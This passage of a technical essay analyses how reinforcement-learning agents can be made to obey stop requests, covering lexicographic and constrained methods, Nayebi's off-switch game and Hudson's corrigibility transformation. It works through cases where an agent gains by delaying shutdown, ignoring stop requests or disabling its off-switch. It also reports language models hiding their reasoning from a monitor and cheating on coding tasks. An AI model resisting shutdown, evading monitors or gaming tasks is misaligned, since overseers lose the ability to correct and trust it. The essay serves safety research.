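If the designer writes a stop requirement as a reward for reaching the switched-off state, the agent can keep putting off stopping. Suppose switching off is worth 1 and delaying by one step reduces this to 0.99. The loss is within a slack of 0.05, so the agent can delay again at every later step while it collects task reward. A penalty for missing a deadline avoids this. At the last step before the deadline, continuing incurs a penalty of 1 and stopping incurs none. The difference exceeds the slack, so the filter discards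 continuing.

Vamplew and colleagues had earlier found another failure, which occurs when the top objective gives rewards before the episode ends. The agent compares only its future reward with the threshold and leaves out the reward it has already received. This is harmless for a stop cost with a threshold of zero, because the robot should obey the next request whether or not it obeyed the last.

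### Ranking objectives with policy gradients

Filtering works by listing every available action, which is impractical when an action is a continuous quantity such as a motor's torque. For such cases, Skalse and colleagues offer a method that adjusts the policy's parameters directly. It first reduces the stop cost until it settles at some level S*, then maximises task reward while keeping the stop cost near that level:

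maximise R(π) − λ[S(π) − S* − τ]

The multiplier λ works as it does with a budget of S* + τ, except that the algorithm finds S* during training. The algorithm runs the two stages together at different speeds instead of one after the other. The critics learn fastest, followed by the policy's updates for stop cost, its updates for task reward, and finally the multiplier.

Each update of the policy is then a weighted sum. If β₁ is the learning rate for stop cost and β₂ the learning rate for task reward, the stop cost has a weight of β₁ + λβ₂ and the task reward a weight of β₂. Dividing by β₂ shows that the algorithm is applying a penalty of:

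λ + β₁/β₂

The theory requires β₂ to shrink faster than β₁, so this penalty grows without limit, but it can grow very slowly. The conditions permit, for example, β₁ = t^(−0.6) and β₂ = t^(−0.9) after t updates. The ratio β₁/β₂ is then t^0.3, which reaches 8, the threshold for obedience in the parcel example, after 1,024 updates. For the robot that misreads 2% of requests, staying in the depot becomes the better choice once the penalty passes 4,608, which would take over a trillion updates. In a run of realistic length, the method therefore applies a rising penalty that may never become large enough to produce the idleness that a true ranking would.

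Skalse and colleagues prove that the method has the same guarantee as the single-reward algorithm it builds on. A standard actor-critic method is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves. PPO has a stronger guarantee, but only for very wide two-layer networks. A local optimum can be a poor policy. If the parcel robot gets stuck ignoring three requests in ten, S* is 0.03, and the multiplier will only keep the policy from doing worse than 0.03, even though a better value is possible.

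### Experiments with safety costs

Skalse and colleagues tested three versions of their approach: LDQN, which filters actions using neural networks, and LA2C and LPPO, which use policy gradients. They compared these with three constrained methods. RCPO is the reward-constrained policy optimisation of Tessler and colleagues. AproPO looks for a policy whose average reward and cost fall within chosen ranges. VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost, and in these tests the cost had to stay below a set level with a probability of at least 0.95. They ran each method ten times in each environment.

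| Environment | Source of cost | Effect on cost | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: balance a pole on a cart | Cart leaves a safe region | All fairly safe except VaR_AC | LDQN highest of the safer methods, then RCPO and AproPO, then LA2C and LPPO |
| GridNav: cross a grid to a goal | Agent enters an unsafe square | LDQN safest; LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC similar; AproPO poor | LA2C and LPPO highest, VaR_AC fairly high, RCPO and AproPO low, LDQN none |
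| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | Collision | All about the same as a random agent | LA2C and RCPO highest |

LDQN collected no reward in GridNav, which looks like the idleness objection in practice. At every step, the environment had a 10% chance of moving the agent in a random direction, so any route near an unsafe square carried some risk, and staying well away was safest. LDQN's tolerance was 5% of the best value, so it would have been close to zero wherever the best available cost was close to zero.

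In Intersection, no method beat a random agent on collisions, but the lexicographic methods learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing "gracefully", because the agent improves on its lower-ranked objective when the top one is too hard. That is reasonable when all the objectives are desirable but none is essential. It also follows the ranking as written, which uses task reward to choose between policies with the same cost.

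This failure behavior is unsuitable for a stop requirement, however. The algorithm doesn't distinguish between obedience that is impossible and obedience it hasn't learned, so it treats a failure to learn as a tie. An untrained parcel robot might ignore half of its stop requests at random, but it also rarely leaves the depot. If training teaches it to deliver without improving its obedience, it will still ignore half of its stop requests and be more dangerous because it is competent. An operator would rather have training stop when obedience fails to improve. That requires an absolute standard, such as a rule against further task training or deployment until the robot's measured stop cost is below a fixed level. A ranking doesn't provide this standard because it only compares policies with one another. RCPO also gained reward in Intersection without reducing collisions, so the trained policy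 still needs to be checked even when training uses a constraint.

Skalse and colleagues also varied LDQN's tolerance in CartSafe from 0 to 1 and found that performance changed only gradually. This offers only limited reassurance about shutdown compliance, because a tolerance of 1 is small relative to the cost limit of 10 used for the constrained methods in CartSafe. If the stop cost can't exceed 1, the same tolerance would permit every action.

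### Projecting gradients instead of adjusting a multiplier

Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm uses no multipliers. It computes a gradient for each objective, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves that objective fastest. It then finds the most important objective still below its threshold and follows that objective's gradient, after removing any part that would harm more important objectives. If this leaves no direction to follow, it makes no update.

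If we remove only enough of an update to leave the higher objectives unchanged to a first approximation, the update can still make them worse, because it has a finite size and the objectives can be curved. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require each update to point at least slightly towards improving the higher objectives, by an adjustable angle. They prove that this never makes a satisfied objective worse if every objective is a smooth concave function of the parameters and the steps are small enough. Neural network policies don't generally meet the concavity condition.

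The algorithm was tested on mazes where thresholded Q-learning fails. When the top objective was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When it was to reach the goal, 4 of 10 did. In a third task with six ranked objectives, the algorithm worked with a suitable angle, while thresholded Q-learning and projection without the extra angle both failed. The algorithm can therefore work where thresholded Q-learning fails, but since three to six of every ten maze runs failed, every trained policy would need a separate check.

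In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed projection further and compared it with both earlier methods. Their agent had to stay on a small map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. After a million training steps, LPPO and the algorithm of Tercan and Prabhu reached the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues explain that both concentrated on the goal early in training and got trapped in a poor policy. In a version with two goals, LPPO again failed to avoid the obstacle, which they attribute to its sensitivity to its multiplier settings. As in Intersection, the agent learned the lower objective but not the higher one, although here a safe policy clearly existed.

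An agent trained with the paper's own method completed every objective in the right order. Before each update, the method picks a random number N and trains the agent only on the top N objectives, so the agent regularly practises the most important ones alone. Without this step, the agent ended up favouring the less important of the two goals. The same researchers designed both the method and the test, and the map is simple, so the comparison with LPPO may not carry over to other problems. The benefit of practising the top objective alone seems more likely to carry over.

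Projection can fail when violations are rare. Suppose the parcel robot ignores 1% of requests, so that one episode in a thousand contains a violation. About 90% of batches of 100 episodes will contain none. If the algorithm estimates gradients directly from the costs in each batch, as Tercan and Prabhu's does, the gradient for stop cost in those batches is zero and there is nothing to project against. The update follows task reward alone, which pushes the robot towards ignoring requests. Sending more requests during training reduces the problem, and so does using a critic that retains information about the cost of earlier violations.

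### Learning to stop before learning the task

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, extend filtering to continuous actions and learn the objectives strictly in order. The agent first learns the stop values alone. It then learns the task using only the actions whose stop value is within a slack ε of the best:

Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a), where c is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for all others

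A permitted action keeps its ordinary task value because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a forbidden action has a value of minus infinity however large its task reward. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, which is zero for forbidden actions. This solves a problem from the previous section, where the entropy bonus made the robot keep ignoring a few requests however high λ rose.

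Because the stop values are learned first, a designer could train them in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and then let the robot learn to deliver on real streets without ever trying an action that the filter forbids. Rietz and colleagues report that their method maintains the priorities during learning and can reuse what it learned for one objective in a new combination. However, the slack applies at every decision, so small losses can add up just as they do with τ, and the protection depends on how accurate the stop values from the simulator are. Qiu and colleagues add that the method can fail when the objectives' values differ in scale, and that it relies on a computationally intensive search over actions.

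Skalse and colleagues give guarantees only for the final policy, not for behaviour during learning. Theorists measure performance during learning by regret, the total shortfall in reward so far compared with always using the best policy. In *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, Hüyük and Tekin (2019) defined a separate regret for each ranked objective in the simplest setting, where an agent repeatedly chooses from the same options. If the agent knows in advance the best option's expected reward on each objective, its regret never exceeds a fixed limit. Without that knowledge, its regret keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of choices it has made.

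If regret in stop cost grew with the square root of the number of episodes, a robot might commit 100 extra violations of stop requests in its first 10,000 episodes and 1,000 in its first million. The rate would fall towards zero, but the violations would never end unless the regret had a fixed limit. A designer often knows that the best possible stop cost is zero, but Hüyük and Tekin require the designer to know the best possible value for every objective, including the task.

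*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (ICML 2025) extends regret bounds to problems where actions change the state. It claims the first proven regret bounds for reinforcement learning with several objectives, and reports that its method still works when the model of the environment is slightly wrong. The bounds apply to linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. They improve on guarantees that hold only after infinite training, but they do not cover deep networks.

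### Language models

Researchers have begun to use ranked objectives to train language models, though so far not for shutdown compliance. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) ranked a correct answer to a mathematics problem above good reasoning, and good reasoning above brevity. They first trained specialist models for the different objectives. A student model then wrote answers, and the algorithm checked each answer against the objectives in order. The specialist for the first objective that an answer failed corrected it. If that correction conflicted with the specialist for a higher-ranked objective, the algorithm removed the conflicting part.

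Jang and colleagues tested the student, which had about 30 billion parameters, on problems from three mathematics competitions. With two specialists, it matched the better specialist on correctness and reasoning and achieved about 47% of the available improvement in brevity. With four, it kept 91% of the gain in correctness, while no rival method kept more than 57%. A method that gave all the objectives equal weight shortened the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, but the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 56%, which is the kind of trade a ranking should prevent.

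Jang and colleagues describe their method as a local heuristic that doesn't guarantee the best policy under the ranking, but it handles failure on the top objective better than LA2C or LPPO. Many training methods for language models score each answer relative to others for the same problem, so if every answer is wrong, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing about correctness. In Jang and colleagues' method, every wrong answer still goes to the specialist for correctness, and is not used to train the lower objectives. They list this as a limitation because the lower objectives can get too little training. It would be an advantage in a model that has to obey stop requests, because the model would get no training on its task from any run where it had ignored a request.

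Designers should also check that a reward described as lexicographic ranks outcomes in the intended order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores them against five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore scores 5, while one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary criteria scores 7. If the primary criteria were about stopping, the model could earn more by failing two of them.

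## A published design that ranks deference above the task

The algorithms in the previous section need a designer to supply the ranked objectives. Nayebi supplies five, with deference to a human at the top and the task at the bottom. He enforces the ranking with weights in an ordinary sum, and proves what an agent that maximises this sum will do. The guarantee is strong enough to be useful for a single decision, but its conditions for a series of decisions exclude almost any practical agent.

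### The off-switch game

The proofs concern a game between an agent and a human, each of whom observes only part of the situation. In the one-round version, the agent sends a message, which may be empty, and makes one of three moves:

- It acts without asking, which also disables the off-switch.
- It proposes an action and waits. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It switches itself off.

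The task has one value if the action goes ahead and another if it doesn't, each at most B in absolute value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. Garber and colleagues later added partial observations and found that giving the human more information can make an agent that only maximises expected task value less willing to wait. Nayebi wanted a design in which the agent waits regardless of what it or the human knows.

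### Five utilities and three weight gaps

| Utility | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| U₂, switch access | 0 if the agent's move leaves unchanged its belief that the off-switch works, and as low as −1 otherwise |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | 0 if the move leaves a set of other measures unchanged, such as whether the power supply works, and as low as −1 otherwise |
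| U₅, task | Between −B and B |

The agent maximises the expected value of α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights fall from α₁ to α₅, and three of them have to exceed the lower ones by a set amount:

W1: α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

W2: α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

W3: α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c_min|

Here |c_min| is the smallest nonzero impact penalty. None of the three conditions includes the weight on switch access, because an agent that waits leaves the switch alone anyway.

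Suppose B = 1, c_min = −0.5 and the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1. The right-hand sides are then 9.5, 3.5 and 4, so all three conditions hold. The proof of Theorem 1 in Nayebi's first version replaces one kind of bad behaviour at a time, and compares the worst score after the change with the best score before it:

| Change | Worst score after | Best score before | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait instead of acting or switching off | 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2 | −10 + 6 + 1 = −3 | Δ₁ = 1 |
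| Tell the truth instead of lying | 10 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 10 | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | Δ₂ = 5 |
| Choose a message with no impact | 10 + 6 − 1 = 15 | 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5 | Δ₃ = 0.5 |

Every margin is positive, so each change raises the score. The best policy therefore always waits, never lies and causes no impact, and it pursues the task only by choosing among the remaining messages. This holds regardless of how the human responds.

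The last row assumes that some truthful message reduces the impact to zero, which isn't obvious. The agent measures impact after the human has replied, so a delivery the human approved can still incur the penalty. With these weights, the smallest penalty is 2.5 points, while the task can make a difference of at most 2, so the agent might do better with a truthful message that persuades the human to refuse.

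### What happens when the agent is imperfect

Theorem 2 puts numbers on the two sources of error mentioned in the first section. The model error is the largest gap between the true weighted sum and the learned one in any history of the game, and the control error is the policy's shortfall in expected score. The chance that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an impact is then at most:

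(control error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

In the example, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16. Most of the bound comes from the smallest margin, the one for impact.

An error limit of 0.01 is demanding. The weights add up to 30, so if all five learned utilities had the same error limit, each could be off by only about 0.0003. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because the errors would grow as much as the margins. The abstract refers to utilities learned to a small mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every history, including those that training never covered.

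The low-impact term creates another problem because beliefs can shift by tiny amounts. |c_min| can therefore be close to zero, in which case W3 requires a very large α₄. Nayebi suggests rounding the penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed step, which solves this but treats a trivial side effect as a noticeable one. He also suggests ignoring penalties below a threshold, but on its own this moves the problem to impacts just above the threshold.

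### Whether a weighted sum counts as a single reward

Nayebi criticises earlier proposals for combining everything into a single utility. He also states a theorem that no single reward can meet the five conditions of Soares and colleagues across a certain class of environments. Yet his own agent maximises the expected value of a single number, a weighted sum. Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights make the four safety terms dominate the task term, and that the theorem therefore doesn't apply.

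The theorem depends on other assumptions besides the use of a single reward. In its environments, shutdown gives zero reward forever, and some disasters give a positive reward. The agent can also take an action that replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one. A reward that includes a penalty for unapproved actions need not share the first two features, but the penalty offers no general protection against the third. In the worked example, the sum lies between −30 and 17, so the constant would be above 34. Tampering would lower the reward by at most 47 points once and raise it by more than 17 points in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth more than 153 points.

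The off-switch game contains no such action, and Nayebi assumes that the designer hard-codes the utilities. The design succeeds in one round because of what its first four terms measure and because the fifth is bounded. Keeping the terms separate may make them easier to learn and audit, but a designer could use their sum as the reward for any ordinary learning algorithm. The weights also have to grow with the value of the task, as any finite penalty does. If a later job is worth five times as much, B rises to 5 and the example violates all three conditions.

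### Why the guarantee fails over many rounds

In the longer game, the agent faces the same choice repeatedly until someone switches it off. It can also create sub-agents, which inherit the five utilities by construction. The agent maximises the discounted total of the weighted sums, so a loss in one round may pay for itself later. Theorem 3 rules this out by requiring each margin to exceed the largest difference that all later rounds could make:

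Δ_j > 2γB_max / (1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅

The weights can satisfy this condition only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. The third margin is |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄. The first four weights are all at least α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 8γα₄/(1 − γ), which means γ < 1/9. If all three margins must meet the condition, the limit falls to 1/11. With the weights from the worked example, it is 1/121, or about 0.008.

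In the first version's proof, Nayebi claims that the condition can be met for any γ below 1/3 when c_min is −1, by raising one weight at a time to widen one margin at a time. But α₄ has to stay below the three weights above it, so raising it far enough means raising them too, which increases B_max. For larger discount factors, Nayebi recommends reward clipping, which caps the size of rewards. Capping the task reward doesn't help, because the limit of 1/9 applies even when the task reward is zero. Capping the whole sum would change the margins, which Nayebi doesn't recalculate. The published version, from February 2026, has the same condition.

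At γ = 1/9, a delivery 20 steps away is worth less than 10⁻¹⁸ of its undiscounted value, so the agent would hardly plan at all.

A better proof might relax the limit but couldn't remove it. Suppose the safety terms are all zero after shutdown, which the definitions leave open, and the agent expects the human to switch it off this round. If it waits, it scores 16 from deference and truthfulness, then nothing. If it disables the switch and acts, it scores −10 − 8 + 6 − 5 + 1 = −16 this round, but it can then go back to "waiting" for approval with the switch disabled. That earns 16 in every later round, since U₁ rewards waiting whether or not the switch works, and U₂ penalises only new changes. Disabling the switch therefore loses 32 points now and gains 16γ/(1 − γ) later, which is a net gain whenever γ is above 2/3, so the deference bonus can give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

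Scoring compliance as 0 and violations as negative, as a stop cost does, would remove this incentive. Disabling the switch would still lose the agent 32 points, while staying on would earn it only task reward, at most 9 points in later rounds at γ = 0.9. But the theorem would need a new proof.

Errors are a bigger problem than the discount factor. The bound on the probability of failure includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. A policy can be nearly optimal and still misbehave in late rounds, because violations there hardly change a steeply discounted total. With the weights from the worked example, γ = 0.005 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.34 for one round and about 67 for two. The two-round bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

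Theorem 3 also guarantees that the human does at least as well as by switching the agent off at the start, provided that g ≥ B, where g is the lowest expected task value in any history without a safety failure. But no task value can exceed B, so every safe history must have the maximum value. The largest total error the theorem allows is proportional to g − B, which is then zero. The guarantee therefore applies only to an agent that makes no errors and always does its task perfectly. It is this narrow because the proof subtracts B for the value of shutting down, as if shutdown were always worth the maximum, and ignores the fact that a vigilant human would stop the agent whenever stopping was better.

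The one-round result avoids this defect because it measures benefit against zero. With B = 1, an average task value of 0.5 in safe histories and a failure bound of 0.16, the expected benefit is at least 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.26. The published version keeps the condition g ≥ B for the longer game.

The second part of Theorem 3 is about how far human oversight has eroded, on a scale from 0 to 1. If no safety failure occurs, the chance that erosion ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). This bound is only slightly below 1. For λ = 0.9 and 20 rounds, it is 98%.

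Nayebi proves that if an attacker can overwrite the utilities, no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For a fixed number of steps, he proposes running the agent repeatedly to estimate how often it violates them. The version of this test in his first proof declares an agent safe if the estimated violation rate is below a quarter. The parcel robot that ignores every stop request would normally pass, because it commits a violation in only 10% of episodes.

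### Asking permission for everything

Every unapproved action counts as a failure in these theorems, even a harmless one. If a delivery takes 20 actions, the best policy asks for approval 20 times. At five seconds per answer, the operator spends 100 seconds on each parcel, which could easily cost more than the robot saves. An operator with 200 robots would have to answer 4,000 requests for each round of deliveries.

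That burden also undermines the guarantee of benefit, which depends on a vigilant human, because people who answer thousands of similar requests tend to approve them all. In Nayebi's example, a human who always says yes approves an action worth −2 when switching off is worth −1. The agent defers perfectly, but the human still gets the worse outcome.

The designer could make the actions larger, so that the robot asks once per delivery. But in this game the human can only stop the robot by refusing a proposal. A robot with permission to deliver a parcel could then drive for 20 steps during which the theorem doesn't cover a request to stop. A refusal also switches the robot off for good, so the operator can't turn down one route and let the robot suggest another.

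U₁ could instead reward obedience to requests that arrive at any time and let the robot do routine work without asking. This would be closer to what an operator means by stop compliance, but it would bring back the incentives to block and provoke requests, which the present design avoids by making the agent ask every time. The proof would then have to rely on U₂ and the other terms to counter those incentives.

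Nayebi did not train an agent in either version of the paper. In the first version, Nayebi called the framework "implementable" and listed stand-ins for each utility in a language model, such as the probability of a stop token for deference. In the published version, Nayebi says the results are not a ready-to-use solution for current language models and recommends finding ways to learn the five utilities.

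### Hudson's transformation

Nayebi's agent still has a reason to resist shutdown, and the design works only while other terms outweigh that reason. Hudson's modified reward, described earlier, is meant to remove it. The agent can refuse a request without penalty, and each action earns the reward it would have earned if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting requests.

The bonus, δ, doesn't have to grow with the value of the task. If a parcel is worth 10, setting off scores 10 if the robot refuses requests and 10 + δ if it accepts them. If the parcel is worth 50, the scores are 50 and 50 + δ. Both scores include the same task value, so even a tiny bonus makes accepting requests score higher, whereas Nayebi's weights would need adjusting.

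Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same if its goal were guaranteed to remain unchanged after every authorised request. He proves that the transformed goal has this property and performs as well as the original until the first request arrives. He also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard. The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, and that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions.

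In the main gridworld experiment, the map could contain two kinds of shutdown tile, one authorised and one not, each with a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable only the unauthorised one, just as a real robot should obey its operator but not a passer-by. Agents with the transformed goal did this at a high rate, while agents trained in the usual ways almost never did.

The experiment with language models changed only the prompt. When the models could disable the monitor, they tried to hide their reasoning from it in 17% of cases under the ordinary goal and 0.1% under the transformed goal. Under the transformed goal, they still cheated on about 92% of the coding tasks. This is expected, because the method makes a model accept being caught without changing the rest of its goal. It also shows that corrigibility helps little if nobody is watching. Hudson expects training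 on the transformed goal to be more robust than a prompt, but hasn't tested this in language models.

The main objection is that the free refusal has to work reliably. Suppose the parcel robot's refusals fail with probability f, so that it sometimes stops even when it refuses. Setting off and refusing requests is then worth 10 − 0.8f, because a request comes in a tenth of episodes and stopping loses 8 points. Disabling the receiver first is worth 9.9. Once f exceeds 1/8, disabling the receiver scores higher under the transformed goal, with or without the bonus. An operator who adds a hard cut-off that the robot can't refuse, as many would want to, may therefore restore the incentive that the method removes.

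The agent must also learn what refusing is worth, so it has to refuse some requests during training. Hudson suggests letting even an accepted request sometimes fail to take effect. That is acceptable in a simulator but hard to justify for a heavy machine among people. Errors in the estimated value of refusing don't affect the choice between accepting and refusing, since the same estimate appears on both sides, but they can affect the choice of action. The values of leaving the receiver on and disabling it differ by only 0.1, so an error slightly larger than that could reverse their order.

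### Preferences only between runs of equal length

According to Hudson's summary, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it has no preference between a short run and a full-length one. Its preferences therefore violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

In the parcel example, suppose a stop request ends a run early, and a run without one goes to full length. Trying to disable the receiver lowers the reward by 0.1 in either case. In a full-length run, the robot earns 10 if it leaves the receiver on and 9.9 if it disables it. In a short run, which can still occur if the attempt to disable the receiver fails, it earns 2 or 1.9. Leaving the receiver on is better at both lengths, so the robot leaves it on. Disabling it would make a full-length run more likely, but the robot has no preference about length, so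 this doesn't affect its choice. The robot needs no bonus to leave the receiver on, so there is no bonus to scale with the task and no reward for provoking stop requests.

Hudson objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the robot has received a stop request and can wait for shutdown either at the kerb or in the traffic lane. If it shuts down, it earns 2 in either place. If the shutdown fails, which happens once in a million times, it earns 10 from waiting in the lane and 9 from waiting at the kerb, because it has to pull out again. The two places earn the same in short runs and the lane earns more in full-length runs, so the robot waits in the lane. It blocks the traffic behind it to prepare for a one-in-a-million failure, though it hasn't resisted the request.

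Hudson adds that the approach can reduce performance. If a breakdown also counts as the end of a run, the parcel robot has no reason to give up 0.1 to prevent one, even when the breakdown would make the delivery fail. The designer would need to separate endings the operator chose from endings nobody wanted, and make the agent indifferent only to the first kind.

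## What a constraint on the average allows in a single episode

A robot can meet its stop-cost budget exactly, in the same conditions it trained in, and still ignore the next stop request. The budget limits an average over many episodes, while an operator who presses the button cares about one. The average does imply a limit on the chance of a violation. If each violation costs 1 and there is no discounting, any episode with a violation has a stop cost of at least 1, so:

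chance of any violation ≤ expected stop cost ≤ d

With d = 0.01, 10,000 deliveries may contain 100 ignored requests, or somewhat more by bad luck, out of about 1,000 requests in all.

Some methods are guaranteed to meet the budget "with high probability". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves such a result and explains that the probability refers to the randomness of learning. If it is 95%, at least 95% of training runs use only policies whose expected cost is within budget. Each of those policies may still ignore a shutdown request in one episode out of a hundred.

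The average also runs over starting states. Suppose the parcel robot works equally often from ten depots. If it ignores every request at one depot and obeys every request at the other nine, its stop cost is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is within budget even though the operator at that one depot can never get it to stop on request.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, observed this in a simulated double pendulum with deterministic physics. Policies trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) or a Lagrange multiplier favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and met the limit on average. Skalse and colleagues define their ranking over the same kind of average, so a tolerance of 0.01 on the whole policy would also permit the tenth depot. Their action filter would not permit it, because it compares actions within a single state.

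### What discounting does to the bound

Many algorithms discount the stop cost, which weakens the bound. If the first violation comes at or before step T, it adds at least γ^T to the discounted cost. Therefore:

chance of a violation by step T ≤ d/γ^T

With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the discounted cost. For a budget of d = 0.01, the bound on the probability of such a violation is 1.5. The bound exceeds 1 after step 458, so it sets no limit on later violations. A better proof wouldn't help, because if every episode contained a shutdown request at step 500, the robot could ignore all of them and still have a discounted cost of 0.0066, which is within budget.

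In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot that makes 50 decisions a second, so a ten-second episode has 500 steps. They wanted to limit the chance that an episode contains any unsafe step to δ, and spread that allowance evenly over the episode's T + 1 steps. With a discount factor γ, they show that the chance of a violation is at most δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^t over all the steps. For δ = 0.01, T = 500 and γ = 0.99, κ is about 30, so the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of a violation rises from 1% to about 30%.

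Dividing the allowance by κ restores the 1% limit but leaves a discounted budget of only δγ^T, or 0.000066. A violation at the first step then has to be about 150 times rarer than the designer intended. Mestres and colleagues kept the discounting anyway because it worked better in practice.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) constrains the undiscounted episode cost and uses discounting only in the critic. A multiplier updated from the undiscounted cost counts late violations at full weight, but a discounted critic still underestimates how much early actions contribute to them.

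### When the expected cost is exactly zero

Stop costs are never negative, so no episode can offset a violation in another. If the expected cost is zero, then by the bound above the probability of a violation is also zero, and the converse holds too. A budget of zero is therefore equivalent to an almost-sure constraint, which must hold with probability one. Discounting doesn't change this, because γ^t is positive at every step. A zero budget also rules out violations at the tenth depot, as long as some episodes start there.

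No finite sample can establish that an expected cost is exactly zero. A robot that ignores a shutdown request in one episode out of 10,000 has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a violation. A trained network that samples its actions is also unlikely to have an expected cost of exactly zero, because it usually gives every action a nonzero probability.

Researchers have proposed several constraints that are meant to say more about single episodes. In the parcel example an episode has at most one request, so the stop cost is 0 or 1. Write p for the chance that it is 1, and take every cost limit to be below 1:

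| Constraint | General requirement | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average cost at most d | p ≤ d |
| Chance constraint | Cost exceeds d in at most a share δ of episodes | p ≤ δ |
| Conditional value-at-risk | Average cost of the worst share α of episodes at most d | p ≤ αd |
| Almost-sure constraint | Cost exceeds d with probability zero | p = 0 |
| State-wise constraint | Cost of every step at most w, in every possible episode | p = 0 |

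When an episode contains a single request, these constraints all limit the same number, so replacing a budget of 0.01 with a 1% chance constraint changes nothing. They differ when one episode can contain several violations, for instance because the operator repeats a request that the robot ignored.

### Chance constraints

Suppose an operator asks a robot to stop 20 times in one episode, and the robot ignores every request. If each ignored request adds 1 to the episode's cost, an expected-cost budget of 0.01 allows one such episode in 2,000. A 1% chance constraint allows one in 100, because it doesn't count how far an episode goes over the limit. For stop compliance, the expected-cost constraint can therefore be stricter than the chance constraint.

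Chance constraints are more useful when small costs are harmless and only a large total matters. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) gives the example of a battery on a small power grid, where the accumulated overload may exceed a threshold in at most 15% of runs. A designer could guarantee this by limiting the expected cost to 15% of the threshold, but that rules out some policies that satisfy the chance constraint. The best return was 4.45525 under the expected-cost constraint and 4.46376 under the chance constraint, a difference of 0.2%.

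Their algorithm adds the remaining budget to the state. It then calculates the chance of going over budget from each combination of state, remaining budget and time. It works backwards from the end of the run, since the chance at one step is the average of the chances at the next. The algorithm has only samples of how the grid behaves, so it uses the worst transition probabilities consistent with them and accepts a policy only if the resulting chance of going over budget is within the limit. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, it chose the best policy in all 60 trials.

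That guarantee requires a finite table of states and a planning routine, which Lu and Yi assume is available. For policies with adjustable parameters, they offer another algorithm that finds only an approximate stationary point, where small changes no longer help. The algorithm then tests the policy on fresh episodes and returns "unresolved" if the policy fails. The test doesn't depend on how the policy is represented or trained, so this part of the guarantee would also hold for a deep network.

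Mestres and colleagues worked with deep networks from the start. Each update follows the direction that improves the task as closely as possible while keeping the estimated constraint satisfied. They prove that, with high probability, constraint violation during training stays below a level that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes. However, they have no tight figure for that bias, and their experiments used too few episodes to meet the theorem's conditions. The policies ran on a real humanoid robot and a real drone without further training, but the theorem's guarantee did not cover them.

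They also found that training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, possibly because one yes-or-no signal per episode is too sparse. They instead used a discounted cumulative cost, with an extra term that encourages the robot to stay away from the edge of the safe region. In a squatting task, this was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with more reward than CPO and nearly the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian. A fixed penalty did about as well with the right weight, but that weight differed a lot between tasks. A stop cost is at least as sparse and has no obvious edge to stay away from, though the policy's probability of ignoring a request might serve as a smoother signal.

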